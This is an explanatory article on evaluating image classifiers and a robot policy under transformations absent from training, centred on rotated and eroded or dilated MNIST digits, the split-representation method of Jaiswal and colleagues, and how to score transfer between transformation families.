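# Testing robustness to unseen transformations by training on one kind and testing on another

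## What does it mean for a transformation to be unseen?

Testing on unseen transformations is a method for evaluating machine-learning models, most often image classifiers. Researchers train a model on inputs altered in one way, such as rotated pictures, and then measure its accuracy on inputs altered in a way absent from the training data, such as blurred pictures. The method is meant to distinguish models that are robust to irrelevant variation in general from those that are robust only to the variation in their training set, which ordinary test accuracy cannot do.

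Handwritten digits are the standard small example. The MNIST collection has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each showing a single digit at 28 by 28 pixels. A classifier takes one image and outputs a digit from 0 to 9. Suppose nearly all its training digits were written with thin pens, and it then receives a 3 written with a felt marker. The strokes are twice as wide, the two openings on the left are narrower, and many pixels have changed value. A person would still read a 3, but the classifier may output 8, and its accuracy on the ordinary test images would have done little to predict the error.

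### Nuisance factors and invariance

Stroke width is a nuisance factor here, a property of the input that should not affect the answer. Achille and Soatto (2017) define this in terms of probability in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. Let x be the input, y the correct answer and n some other property. Then n is a nuisance for the task if it affects x but is independent of y. Independence is equivalent to zero mutual information I(y; n), which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. For example, knowing that a digit has thick strokes should not help anyone guess which digit it is.

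The condition depends on the task, because a transformation that is a nuisance for one task may be informative for another. A digit's slant, for example, is irrelevant to reading it but useful for identifying who wrote it. This dependence on the task is central to the theory in *Visual Representations* (2014). The condition also depends on the data. If the 1s in a training set happen to have thinner strokes than the 8s, thickness predicts the label in that set, and a model can lower its training error by using it. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of face recognition, where a model that has learned to associate lighting with identity will do badly when the lighting changes.

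A model is invariant to a nuisance factor if its output, or its internal representation, stays the same when that factor changes. For a classifier f and a rotation g, this means f(g·x) = f(x). *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) contrasts invariance with equivariance, where the output should change along with the input. If an object moves to the left, its name should stay the same, but a box drawn around it should move left too.

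Invariance also differs from accuracy. A program that answers "3" to everything is perfectly invariant but useless. *Manitest* (Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) scores invariance by the size of the smallest transformation that changes a classifier's label for an image, averaged over many images. On MNIST, a convolutional network and a classifier built on a fixed mathematical transform had nearly the same error rates, 0.7% and 0.8%. Their invariance scores for shifting the image were 1.7 and 2.1, so the slightly less accurate classifier was more invariant to shifts.

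How much a transformation appears to affect a model also depends on where in the model the effect is measured. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) applied ten corruptions (non-adversarial degradations such as noise, blur or fog) to photographs and passed them through three classifiers. Each classifier first turns the image into a list of numbers, then scores it on a set of human-readable concepts, then picks a class. At the harshest setting on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the list of numbers kept an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with its undamaged counterpart, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet the top-scoring concept changed in 82 to 91% of images, and accuracy fell from 70–75% to 27–35%. An internal representation can therefore look fairly stable even when the answer computed from it is very unstable. Measuring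 accuracy on transformed inputs avoids this problem because it uses only the final answer, but it doesn't show where in the model the damage happened.

### Families, severities and augmentation

A transformation family is a set of input changes of one kind, usually indexed by strength, or severity. For example, all rotations of an image in its own plane form a family with a single parameter, the angle. In other families, severity may be the noise level or the width of a blur. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) writes each setting as a pair (c, ℓ), where c is the type of corruption and ℓ is its level.

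Severity levels are not comparable across families of transformations. Zhang and colleagues calibrated each of their ten corruptions on a five-step scale. At step five, their three classifiers had 5 to 9% accuracy on ImageNet under Gaussian noise, but 47 to 54% when patches of the image were masked out. Raising the severity can also change the problem instead of just making it harder. Islam and colleagues show an MNIST 4 whose apparent class changes under one kind of noise, as its strokes thicken until the opening at the top closes and it looks like a 9.

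A family of transformations can be defined broadly or narrowly. Islam and colleagues group rotation, shear, translation and scaling together as geometric corruptions. Under this definition, a model trained on rotation and tested on shear has already seen the test family, but it has not if all rotations are one family and all shears another. The narrow definition is more convenient because strength then means one thing within each family, but it lets transformations count as unseen too easily. After training on rotation, both shear and fog count as unseen, and there is no reason to expect them to be equally hard.

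Data augmentation, the usual way to train a model on a family of transformations, adds transformed copies of the training examples and leaves their labels unchanged. Common choices are flips, crops and small random changes of brightness. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) credits such methods with better average robustness at little computational cost. Models trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy under natural corruptions. When Fawzi and Frossard added randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled digits to the training set of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, its invariance score for those changes rose by around 50%. Its score was then higher than that of a convolutional network trained without augmentation.

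Jaiswal and colleagues argue that a model trained with augmentation becomes robust by inclusion, meaning that it learns to attach each variation it has seen to the right label and learns nothing about variations it has not seen. If they are right, a digit classifier trained on rotated 3s has memorised what several kinds of tilted 3 look like but has not learned in general to ignore how a 3 is drawn. Researchers test models on unseen transformations largely to find out how far this is true.

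### New images, new severities, new families

"Unseen" can mean at least three things, and results for one get mistaken for results for another.

The mildest test uses new images with familiar transformations. For example, a classifier trained on digits rotated by up to 45 degrees is tested on other digits rotated by the same angles. This is ordinary generalisation with a more varied dataset, and networks tend to do well at it. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) reports strong invariance to a trained transformation even for objects from classes absent from the training data.

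A harder test uses the same family of transformations but changes the severity. Jaiswal and colleagues trained on digits rotated by 0, ±22.5 and ±45 degrees and tested on digits rotated by ±55 and ±65 degrees. These test angles lie outside the trained range, so the test measures extrapolation. Testing at 30 degrees would also use a new angle, but it would measure interpolation because 30 lies between two trained angles.

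Schott and colleagues studied both cases with more than 2,000 models, using simple images whose size, colour, position and other properties they controlled. For example, they might train a model to predict these properties from images of small and medium objects, then test it on large ones. Performance dropped sharply on properties outside the trained range, and the predictions tended to be close to the training average. This drop is less relevant to invariance than how well the models predicted the other properties in the same images, because a digit classifier only has to disregard the transformed property, not measure it. When only one property, such as size, fell outside the trained range, the models generally predicted the others nearly as well as in an ordinary test, although performance varied much more between models.

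The hardest of these tests, and the subject from here on, uses a new family of transformations. For example, the model trains on rotation and is tested on changes in stroke thickness. No angle of rotation makes a stroke thicker, so the model could succeed only through something the two families share or a more general insensitivity to how a digit is drawn. Schott and colleagues distinguish their own work from tests of this sort, in which blur or noise first appears at test time. In one such test, from the 2021 study of novel objects, networks had to pick out the same object from several candidates after a transformation other than the one they were trained on. Apart from brightness and contrast, training on one transformation did not generalise to the others, even though the same networks could handle their trained transformation on completely new objects.

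In all these senses, a transformation is unseen only relative to a particular training set, so a claim that it is unseen is only as reliable as the record of what went into training. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) describes a standard training recipe that already included zooming out and brightness changes over the same ranges as the two test perturbations. The researchers trained a second classifier without the overlapping augmentations and based their conclusions about robustness on it, although the full recipe scored higher on clean images.

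Zhang and colleagues list sensor noise, blur, bad weather, compression artefacts and dead pixels as changes that deployed systems encounter, but nobody can complete such a list in advance. If designers could, they could augment with every change and test on it, and would have little need for a held-out family. Jaiswal and colleagues note that knowledge of the possible nuisance factors is often hard to obtain, and *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) describes the perturbations that reliable deployment has to withstand as diverse, unknown and evolving. A family left out of training stands in for the changes that nobody thought of, though how well it does so is open to dispute.

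### Erosion and dilation

For digits, two operations called erosion and dilation change the stroke width. Centre a small window on a pixel and look at all the values inside it. Erosion replaces the pixel with the smallest of those values and dilation replaces it with the largest, following the definitions in scikit-image's *Morphological Filtering*, a guide to a widely used image-processing library. Repeat for every pixel, always reading from the original image. Here is a single row of pixels crossing a bright stroke three pixels wide, with a window of three:

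```
original   0 0 1 1 1 0 0
eroded     0 0 0 1 0 0 0
dilated    0 1 1 1 1 1 0
```

In the eroded row, the third pixel turns to 0 because its window holds 0, 1, 1, and the smallest value is 0. Only the middle pixel stays 1, because its window is all 1s. In the dilated row, the second pixel turns to 1 because its window holds 0, 0, 1, and the largest value is 1. Erosion therefore removes one pixel from each side of the stroke, and dilation adds one. In two dimensions, this happens all around the edge. With a 3-by-3 window, erosion shrinks the 3-by-3 block of 1s in scikit-image's *Morphological operations* to a single pixel, and dilation grows it to a 5-by-5 block. A larger window gives a higher severity.

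All of this assumes bright strokes on a dark background. MNIST files follow that convention, with 0 for the background and 255 for the stroke, according to a copy of the file-format description on GitHub. The effects swap for dark ink on a bright page, and a tutorial from OpenCV, another image library, shows erosion making black letters thicker. Fawzi and Frossard also use "dilation" for a different transformation, enlarging or shrinking the whole image.

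Rotation and erosion also differ in whether they can be undone. Turning a rotated digit back recovers it, apart from some blurring. Erosion can't be reversed in this way, because a window three pixels wide completely removes a stroke two pixels wide, and the output doesn't show where the stroke was. The score in *Manitest* requires transformations that have inverses, so it can handle rotation but not erosion. Achille and Soatto's definition of a nuisance doesn't require inverses, so it covers both.

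### A notation for the results

A(s→t) is the accuracy of a model trained on family s and tested on family t, where 0 means no transformation. A(0→0) is the ordinary test accuracy, A(rotation→rotation) is the accuracy on new digits with familiar rotations, and A(rotation→dilation) is the accuracy on thickened digits after training on rotated ones. The notation omits severity, so anyone reporting these accuracies has to state the severity separately.

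A value of A(s→t) is hard to interpret on its own. A classifier trained on rotated digits might read thickened digits well because thickening is easy to handle, even if the rotations contributed nothing. Comparing its accuracy, A(rotation→dilation), with the untransformed reference, A(0→dilation), isolates rotation's contribution. The untransformed reference is the accuracy of the same model trained without any of the transformations and tested on the same thickened digits. Transfer is the change in performance on the test family caused by training on the other family, here the difference between those two accuracies. The matched reference, A(dilation→dilation), shows what training directly on the test family can achieve.

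The order of s and t matters. *Towards Robust Protective Perturbation against DeepFake Face Swapping* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a full grid of this kind for 30 transformations, with a row for each training transformation and a column for each test transformation. The paper optimises faint patterns that people could add to their photographs to spoil face-swapping software, so the grid measures how much of the person's identity survives the swap, and lower values mean better protection. The value was 0.52 with no protection. Patterns optimised to survive a box blur also worked on images with added noise, where the values were no higher than 0.38. But on blurred images, patterns optimised to survive noise gave no protection, with values of 0.52 to 0.53. Classifiers may behave differently, but this asymmetry is reason enough to measure A(s→t) and A(t→s) separately.

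## How does the test with rotated, eroded and dilated digits work, and what did it find?

Jaiswal and colleagues trained several networks on rotated MNIST digits, then tested them on digits with thinner or thicker strokes. They wanted to show that a network does better if it separates the information that identifies a digit from everything else in the image. The network they designed to do this was the most accurate of those they compared. Their explanation of why a rival method did badly is less convincing, and results the same group published a year later count against it.

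### The two sets of digits

The researchers made two variants of MNIST. One, MNIST-ROT, contains the rotated digits from the extrapolation example in the previous section, with an angle picked at random for each image. Every network trained on digits rotated by 0, ±22.5 and ±45 degrees, and was tested on those five angles as well as ±55 and ±65 degrees.

MNIST-DIL, which was used only for testing, consists of ordinary MNIST digits that have been eroded or dilated. Its severity is the kernel size, meaning the width of the window used by the operation. The four settings were −2, 2, 3 and 4, where the minus sign marks erosion. A square kernel of size k changes the width of a stroke by k − 1 pixels, so the erosion makes strokes one pixel thinner and the dilations make them one, two or three pixels thicker. In an image 28 pixels wide, three extra pixels can double the width of a stroke and may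 fill in the holes that tell some digits apart.

In the notation of the previous section, the MNIST-DIL scores are values of A(rotation→erosion) and A(rotation→dilation). All the networks were trained on rotation, so comparing them tests the training method. The comparison can't show whether training on rotation helped with changes in stroke width, because the researchers reported no network trained only on upright digits.

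### Inclusion and exclusion

Ordinary data augmentation gives robustness by inclusion, which covers only the variations in the training set. Jaiswal and colleagues argued instead for robustness by exclusion, which means removing a nuisance factor, such as rotation angle, from the representation the network uses to choose a label. If that representation contains nothing about the angle, a 3 rotated by 55 degrees should have the same representation as an upright 3, and the network should read it correctly without any training at 55 degrees.

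This argument is incomplete, because the network is trained on only five angles, and the way it learns to discard the angle may not work on a sixth.

Methods for excluding nuisance factors already existed in 2018, but several needed every training image to be labelled with the factor, such as the angle of each digit. Such labels are often unavailable, so the new method uses only the digit labels. In principle, it discards whatever does not help identify the digit, including factors nobody has thought of.

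Stroke width is a good test of the difference. The training data had no labels for it, so a method that relies on nuisance labels had no direct way to remove it. The unlabelled method did have a way, because MNIST digits vary naturally in stroke width and the network could learn to discard that variation along with the angle. (For the same reason, stroke width was not completely new to any of the networks.)

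### How the network splits an image in two

The network starts with an encoder, which turns an image x into two lists of numbers, e1 and e2. e1 should contain everything needed to identify the digit, and e2 should contain the rest, such as the angle. A predictor reads e1 alone and outputs a digit. Training the predictor makes e1 informative about the digit, but it doesn't prevent e1 from also containing the angle.

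A third component, the decoder, encourages the encoder to move the angle into e2. The decoder reconstructs the original image from e2 and a noisy copy of e1, in which dropout sets randomly chosen entries to zero on each pass. Reconstructing a tilted digit accurately requires its angle, and any entry of e1 may be missing, so the reconstruction is more accurate if the encoder stores the angle in e2. Without the noise, the encoder could put the whole image into e1 and leave e2 empty, and both the predictor and the decoder would work well.

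Even with the noise, the angle could end up in both lists. To prevent this, the researchers added two more networks, the disentanglers. One predicts e2 from e1, and the other predicts e1 from e2. If the two lists share information, these predictions can be partly right. Training alternates between making the disentanglers more accurate and changing the encoder so that they fail, with five updates to the disentanglers for each update to the rest of the model. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* (Jaiswal, Wu and colleagues, 2019), an extended version of the work, explains that during the encoder's updates, the target for each disentangler is a list of random numbers between −1 and 1. This pushes the encoder towards producing lists from which a disentangler can predict nothing better than noise.

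The full loss, which training minimises for the encoder, predictor and decoder, is

```
L = α · L_pred(y, Pred(e1))
  + β · L_dec(x, Dec(ψ(e1), e2))
  + γ · L_dis(e1, e2)
```

Here y is the correct digit and ψ is the dropout noise. The first term is the predictor's error, the second is the reconstruction error, and the third penalizes information that e1 and e2 share. The researchers used α = 100, β = 0.1 and γ = 1 on every dataset.

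The balance between α and β matters most. If β is close to zero, reconstruction has little effect on training, so the network becomes an ordinary classifier and nothing keeps the angle out of e1. If β is too large, even information the predictor needs moves into e2. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* confirms this by holding α at 100 and raising β from 0.000001 to 1, which made accuracy on the rotated digits first rise and then fall.

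After training, the classifier needs only the encoder and predictor, so it takes no more computation to run than a normal one. It can also be compared cleanly with an encoder and predictor trained alone, which the researchers trained on the same rotated digits as an example of inclusion. They also trained a version with the decoder but without the disentanglers, to see how much the disentanglers contributed.

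### Methods that use the angle labels

The main baseline was Controllable Adversarial Invariance (CAI), a 2017 method by Xie and colleagues. CAI has an encoder, a predictor, and a discriminator that predicts the nuisance factor, here the rotation angle, from the representation. During training, the discriminator's error signal reaches the encoder with its sign reversed, so the encoder learns to make the angle harder to predict. CAI's training used the angle of every training digit as a label and had no term for stroke width.

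*Unified Adversarial Invariance* adds three more methods that use angle labels:

- NN+MMD is an ordinary network with a penalty on the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much the distribution of representations differs from one angle to another.
- The Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) learns to reconstruct its input, receives the angle as an extra input, and uses the same kind of penalty. Its encoder accepts only the five trained angles, so the researchers could not test it at ±55 or ±65 degrees.
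- The Conditional Variational Information Bottleneck (CVIB) limits the mutual information between the representation and the angle directly, with no adversary.

CVIB comes from Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*. Write r for the representation and n for the nuisance factor. They showed that

```
I(r; n) ≤ I(r; x) − H(x | n) − E[log p(x | r, n)]
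```

The term I(r; x) measures how much information the representation r holds about the image x. H(x | n) is constant, so it doesn't affect training. The last term, including its minus sign, is the reconstruction error of a decoder that receives both the representation and the angle. Since the decoder already has the angle, a second copy in r would not improve the reconstruction but would still add to I(r; x). Minimising the bound therefore removes the angle from r.

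Moyer and colleagues argued that an adversary provides no such upper bound. If the discriminator predicts the angle badly, the angle may be gone from the representation, or the discriminator may just be weak, so training can stop while the representation still contains plenty of information about the angle. The same caution applies to measuring invariance afterwards, because the usual measurement also depends on a network's predictions.

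### Results on the rotated digits

To measure how much of the angle was left, the researchers trained a separate network to predict it from the finished representation. With five possible angles, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.2, and a lower value means that less of the angle remains. The results from Jaiswal and colleagues were:

| | CAI | Split network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit accuracy, trained angles | 0.958 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
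| Digit accuracy, ±55° | 0.826 | 0.856 | 0.826 |
| Digit accuracy, ±65° | 0.662 | 0.696 | 0.674 |
| Accuracy of recovering the angle | 0.384 | 0.338 | 0.586 |

The split network scored best in every row. It beat the plain network by only 0.3 percentage points on the trained angles, but by 3.0 points at ±55 degrees. This fits the idea that exclusion matters more for variations outside the training set.

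However, the split network's advantage is small compared with the drop in both networks. Between the trained angles and ±65 degrees, the split network lost 28 points and the plain network lost 30. If exclusion had worked as argued, the split network should have lost very little.

One reason might be that the exclusion was incomplete, because recovery of the angle, at 0.338, was still well above guessing. Most of the angle information did move to e2 as intended, and a network could recover the angle from e2 with an accuracy of 0.77. In a two-dimensional plot of the representations of digits at ±55 degrees, the plain network's representations of some digits formed separate clusters for the two angles, while the split network's did not.

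CAI's results are a reason not to rely on the recovery score. CAI removed much more information about the angle than the plain network did, but it performed no better at ±55 degrees and slightly worse at ±65 degrees.

### Results on the eroded and dilated digits

On MNIST-DIL, the digit accuracies were:

| Kernel size | CAI | Split network | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (erosion) | 0.816 | 0.880 | 0.872 |
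| 2 | 0.933 | 0.958 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.795 | 0.874 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 0.519 | 0.606 | 0.534 |

The split network again did best throughout. It beat the plain network by 0.8 points under erosion, and by 1.6, 2.7 and 7.2 points as the dilation became more severe. Only the 7.2-point lead is large, and the split network still misclassified 39% of the digits at that setting.

The version without disentanglers scored 0.870, 0.940, 0.853 and 0.550, close to the plain network except at kernel 4, where it was 1.6 points better. Adding the disentanglers raised the score at kernel 4 by another 5.6 points. Reconstructing the image was therefore not enough, and most of the improvement seems to come from separating e1 from e2.

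This is decent evidence that the split helped with a change absent from training. It is weaker evidence for the proposed reason, that stroke width had moved out of e1, because the MNIST-DIL results only measure digit accuracy and the recovery test covers only the angle. When the researchers drew images from e2 alone, they saw the angle and some other variation that they found hard to interpret. Stroke width may have been part of it. But the extra loss terms could also have made the network a slightly better classifier in general, and its small lead on the trained angles is consistent with that.

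### How much does exclusion add?

*Unified Adversarial Invariance* includes an experiment that separates the benefit of augmentation from the benefit of exclusion. The researchers trained a generator to turn random numbers into new images of clothing in the style of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset with ten kinds of clothes. Numbers further from the average give more unusual images. The researchers added images made from numbers two standard deviations from the average to the training set and tested on images made from numbers three standard deviations away.

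A plain network trained only on real pictures classified 64.0% of these extreme images correctly. Adding the generated images to its training raised this to 87.6%, and switching to the split network raised it to 88.9%. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, the same three setups scored 41.4%, 53.5% and 55.8%. On both datasets, most of the improvement came from adding the generated images, and the split network added one or two percentage points.

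These extreme images came from the same generator as the extra training images, so they tested a higher severity, not a new family, and inclusion should do well here. Still, the experiment includes a network trained without any of the added variation, which the digit test lacks. The results suggest that the difference between inclusion and exclusion matters less in practice than the 2018 argument implies.

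### Does removing a labelled factor make a network worse at others?

On MNIST-DIL, CAI did worse than the plain network at every kernel size. Jaiswal and colleagues also took this as a sign that removing a labelled factor can make a network worse at handling unlabelled ones. If they are right, training a network to ignore rotation could make it more fragile to other changes.

The numbers for CAI match the paper's description, but CAI was already 1.6 points behind the plain network on digits at the trained angles, before any change to the strokes. On MNIST-DIL, it was behind by 5.6 points at kernel −2, 0.9 at 2, 5.2 at 3 and 1.5 at 4. The deficits at 2 and 4 are no larger than the one at the trained angles, so CAI could simply have been a worse digit classifier with some particular weakness at −2 and 3.

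A claim about supervised removal also needs more than one supervised method. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* has four, and it repeats the claim more broadly, stating that earlier methods do significantly worse than the plain baselines. Its own results do not support this:

| Kernel size | NN+MMD | VFAE | CAI | CVIB | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (erosion) | 0.870 | 0.807 | 0.816 | 0.844 | 0.872 |
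| 2 | 0.944 | 0.916 | 0.933 | 0.933 | 0.942 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.818 | 0.795 | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| 4 | 0.574 | 0.548 | 0.519 | 0.586 | 0.534 |

NN+MMD was better than the plain network at kernel sizes 2, 3 and 4, and only 0.2 points worse under erosion. VFAE and CVIB were worse at the three milder settings but better at kernel 4, CVIB by more than five points. Only CAI was worse in every setting. Overall, the plain network did better in eleven of the sixteen comparisons with a labelled method. These mixed results support the claim "can worsen performance", but not a much stronger one.

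CAI may also not be a fair example of removal. On a set of computer-drawn chairs seen from different directions, it removed almost none of the information about direction, which could be recovered from its representation with an accuracy of 0.69, against 0.70 for the plain network and 0.25 for guessing. A later paper, *Discovery and Separation of Features for Invariant Representation Learning* (Jaiswal, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2019), reports an even clearer failure with photographs of faces. CAI trained to remove the lighting left it recoverable 99% of the time, and CAI trained to remove the pose left it recoverable 98% of the time. Moyer and colleagues found that an adversary could guess a protected characteristic from CAI's representation of income data with 88.8% accuracy, when always guessing the most common value would give 67.5%. CAI did remove much of the information about angle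 from MNIST digits, but these failures make it risky to treat its results as typical of removal by label.

The face experiment supports a weaker version of the claim. Training VFAE with lighting labels cut the recovery of lighting to 0.41 but left pose recoverable at 0.65. Training it with pose labels cut the recovery of pose to 0.29 but left lighting at 0.80. Guessing would give 0.25 for lighting and 0.20 for pose, so removing one labelled factor left much of the other in place. This is a reason to expect no help with an unlabelled factor, but not to expect harm.

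The amount of angle information left in the representation also doesn't explain which methods did better on thicker strokes. *Unified Adversarial Invariance* reports that the angle could be recovered with an accuracy of 0.531 from NN+MMD and 0.384 from CAI, so the method that kept more of the angle did better on MNIST-DIL. But the recovery scores differ between papers. Jaiswal, Moyer and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, give 0.380 for NN+MMD, although the digit accuracies are the same in both papers and both describe the recovery test as a two-layer network trained afterwards. Their scores for VFAE and CVIB are also lower, at 0.389 and 0.382. By these later figures, all four labelled methods removed the angle about equally well, yet their digit accuracies at kernel 3 ranged from 0.795 to 0.855.

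### What happened when the angle disappeared completely

If leftover angle information was what held the split network back, a better method of removing it should have helped. The group tried two.

*Discovery and Separation of Features*, or DSF, keeps the idea of two lists but replaces the dropout noise with explicit limits on information. Training maximises

```
J = α · I(e1; y) + I(x; {e1, e2}) − λ · I(e1; x) − γ · I(e1; e2)
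```

The first two terms reward e1 for containing information about the digit, and the two lists together for containing information about the image. The third penalises e1 for containing more information about the image than it needs, and the fourth penalises overlap between the lists. Jaiswal and colleagues showed that the 2018 objective is a looser version of this one. Dropout makes e1 an unreliable place to store the angle but doesn't directly limit what e1 contains, which may be why some information about the angle stayed there.

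They tested two full versions of DSF and a reduced version that only compresses a single list. The stronger of the full versions measures the overlap between e1 and e2 with a statistical test of dependence. Its scores are averages over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.002 or less:

| | 2018 split network | Reduced DSF | Full DSF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of recovering the angle | 0.338 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
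| Kernel −2 (erosion) | 0.880 | 0.891 | 0.907 |
| Kernel 2 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| Kernel 3 | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.892 |
| Kernel 4 | 0.606 | 0.608 | 0.610 |

Recovery of the angle fell all the way to the level of guessing. Accuracy at kernel 4, the hardest of the settings, rose by 0.4 points. At the milder settings the improvement was between 1.2 and 2.7 points, so DSF was a better method overall, but the removal of the angle does not account for it. The reduced and full versions had identical recovery scores and still differed by 1.6 points on eroded digits. Removing the trained nuisance factor and resisting a new one are therefore separate achievements, and success at the first is a poor guide to the second. (Accuracy at kernel 4 may also have a low ceiling, if dilation has made some of the digits unreadable.)

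The rotation results support the same conclusion. The full version of DSF classified 98.1% of digits correctly at the trained angles, 87.3% at ±55 degrees and 73.2% at ±65. A network whose output was the same at every angle would be equally accurate at all of them. Jaiswal and colleagues describe a recovery score of 0.200 as perfect invariance to the angle, but the recovery test used only the five trained angles. The score means that a small network could not tell those five apart, and it does not show how the representation behaves at other angles.

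The other attempt, *Invariant Representations through Adversarial Forgetting*, uses angle labels again. Its encoder stores everything about the image, and a separate network produces a mask of numbers between 0 and 1 that multiplies the representation. A discriminator guesses the angle from what is left, and its error signal changes only the mask. Recovery of the angle fell to 0.201. The network misread 0.9% of digits at the trained angles, 13.7% at ±55 degrees and 27% at ±65 degrees, which is 1.4, 0.7 and 3.4 points lower than the 2018 split network. So hiding the trained angles almost completely did not make the network reliable even at new angles of rotation. The paper does not include MNIST-DIL.

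### The reviewers' complaints and the later history of the test

The paper by Jaiswal and colleagues appeared at NIPS 2018, a machine-learning conference that published its reviews. One reviewer complained that the results had no standard deviations, asked how many independent runs there had been, and expected proper statistics in the final version. The final tables still give a single number for each result. That matters little for the gap of 7.2 points at kernel 4, but the gap of 0.8 points under erosion could be chance. The follow-up papers report five runs, but mainly for their own new methods, so no spread has been published for the plain network or the 2018 split network.

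The reviewers also found the baselines weak. One noted that most comparisons were with CAI alone. Another asked how the method would compare with a spatial transformer network, which learns to turn or shift its input into a standard position before classifying it. This network would have been a strong baseline on MNIST-ROT because it can learn to undo rotations. Its performance on MNIST-DIL is harder to predict, because turning and shifting a digit cannot make its strokes thinner. A comparison on both datasets could have shown whether a method built for one kind of change does worse on another.

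Two of the three reviewers thought the data too simple. One called almost all the tasks "toyish" and suspected that the reconstruction part of the method would become harder to train on larger and more detailed images. This concern is specific to the design, because the decoder has to reproduce the whole image to draw nuisance information into e2, and a photograph has a background, other objects and fine texture that an image of a handwritten digit mostly lacks. The group's later tests on faces and chairs used richer images than MNIST, but each image still had one centred object, and the researchers controlled the few nuisance factors.

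MNIST-DIL seems to have had no users outside the group that made it, and later digit tests took other forms. *Weakly Supervised Invariant Representation Learning Via Disentangling Known and Unknown Nuisance Factors* (2022) uses coloured digits, with the colours of the digit and background as known nuisance factors and the rotation angle as an unknown one. Like the 2018 test, it examines what happens to a factor without labels, but that factor is rotation instead of stroke width. *MNIST-C* (2019) is broader and applies 15 corruptions, chosen to expose many kinds of failure, to the MNIST test images.

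*Morpho-MNIST* (2018) controls stroke width more carefully than MNIST-DIL. It also thins and thickens digits by erosion and dilation, but it first estimates each digit's stroke width and scales the operation to match, so that strokes become about 70% thinner or 100% thicker. MNIST-DIL applies the same kernel to every digit, so each setting changes some digits mildly and others severely. For example, an erosion that removes one pixel takes half the width of a two-pixel stroke but only a quarter of a four-pixel one.

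## How should transfer between transformations be scored?

After training on rotated digits, the plain network classified 53.4% of digits correctly at the most severe dilation in MNIST-DIL. That accuracy depends on how hard the test family is, how robust the network would have been without augmentation, and how much robustness the training family added. Only the last of these is transfer, and raw accuracy doesn't separate it from the other two.

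### The two references

Separating them requires two more models, one for the untransformed reference, A(0→t), and one for the matched reference, A(t→t). The first reference measures how robust the model is without training on transformations, and the second measures how hard the family is for a model trained on it. All three models need the same architecture, original examples and amount of training, because differences in any of these would also affect the comparison.

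The MNIST-DIL tables published by Jaiswal and colleagues contain neither reference, and the group's later papers don't add either one. If a plain network trained on upright digits would have classified 45% of the most dilated digits correctly, rotation training added about 8 points. If it would have classified 60% correctly, rotation training lowered accuracy. The published ranking of methods would be the same in both cases.

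### A normalised score

A gain in percentage points is hard to compare across test families. Nine points is nearly everything available if training on the test family itself would gain ten, but very little if it would gain 65. Dividing by the gain from matched training puts the families on one scale:

```
T(s→t) = (A(s→t) − A(0→t)) / (A(t→t) − A(0→t))
```

A score of 0 means that training on s did not change performance on t, and 1 means that it worked as well as training on t. A negative score means that training on s made performance on t worse.

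The formula is introduced here for illustration and is not a standard metric, but it is close to a score that Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) proposed in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*. Their score combines the same two references to find redundant corruptions in a benchmark. It divides each accuracy by the model's accuracy on clean images, averages the two directions, s→t and t→s, and replaces a negative result with zero. Those choices make sense for redundancy, which has no direction, but they can hide negative transfer and differences between the two directions.

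Either score requires training one model per family plus one on clean data, which can take a long time. Laugros and colleagues needed two weeks on a single graphics processor to train thirty models, covering fifteen corruptions with two architectures.

### A robot trained on four corruptions

*REDACT* (Kirdwichai, Driskell-Poole and colleagues, 2026) reports a complete grid with both references. The model is a policy, a program that chooses a robot's movements. It steers a simulated four-legged robot over ramps, gaps, hurdles and steps. The policy relies partly on depth images, in which each pixel records a distance instead of a colour. A run succeeds if the robot reaches all eight checkpoints.

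The researchers corrupted the depth images in four ways. At the highest severity, which all the results below use, the corruptions were:

- Flying pixels: 10% of pixels take a random depth between 0 and 2 metres.
- Gaussian noise: every pixel's depth shifts by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres.
- Perlin dropout: up to 20% of pixels go missing, in irregular patches that change over time.
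- Vine occlusion: in 20% of frames, a strip eight pixels wide appears very close to the camera, like a hanging vine.

They trained one policy with a shallow convolutional network (ConvNet) on clean images and one with each of the four corruptions, then tested all five policies on clean images and on every corruption. The table gives success rates in percent, with the half-width of each 95% confidence interval.

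| ConvNet trained on | Clean | Flying pixels | Gaussian | Perlin | Vine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 85.9 ± 2.3 | 9.3 ± 1.9 | 37.3 ± 1.6 | 4.4 ± 1.8 | 38.1 ± 3.6 |
| Flying pixels | 91.1 ± 3.5 | 87.0 ± 3.9 | 84.0 ± 2.6 | 13.4 ± 2.1 | 46.9 ± 5.6 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.0 ± 3.0 | 66.3 ± 3.8 | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 17.3 ± 3.2 | 41.4 ± 1.6 |
| Perlin dropout | 77.9 ± 4.1 | 35.6 ± 4.3 | 72.1 ± 4.3 | 69.2 ± 3.4 | 41.3 ± 3.7 |
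| Vine occlusion | 88.3 ± 2.6 | 1.9 ± 0.7 | 25.3 ± 2.8 | 3.5 ± 0.4 | 83.0 ± 2.3 |

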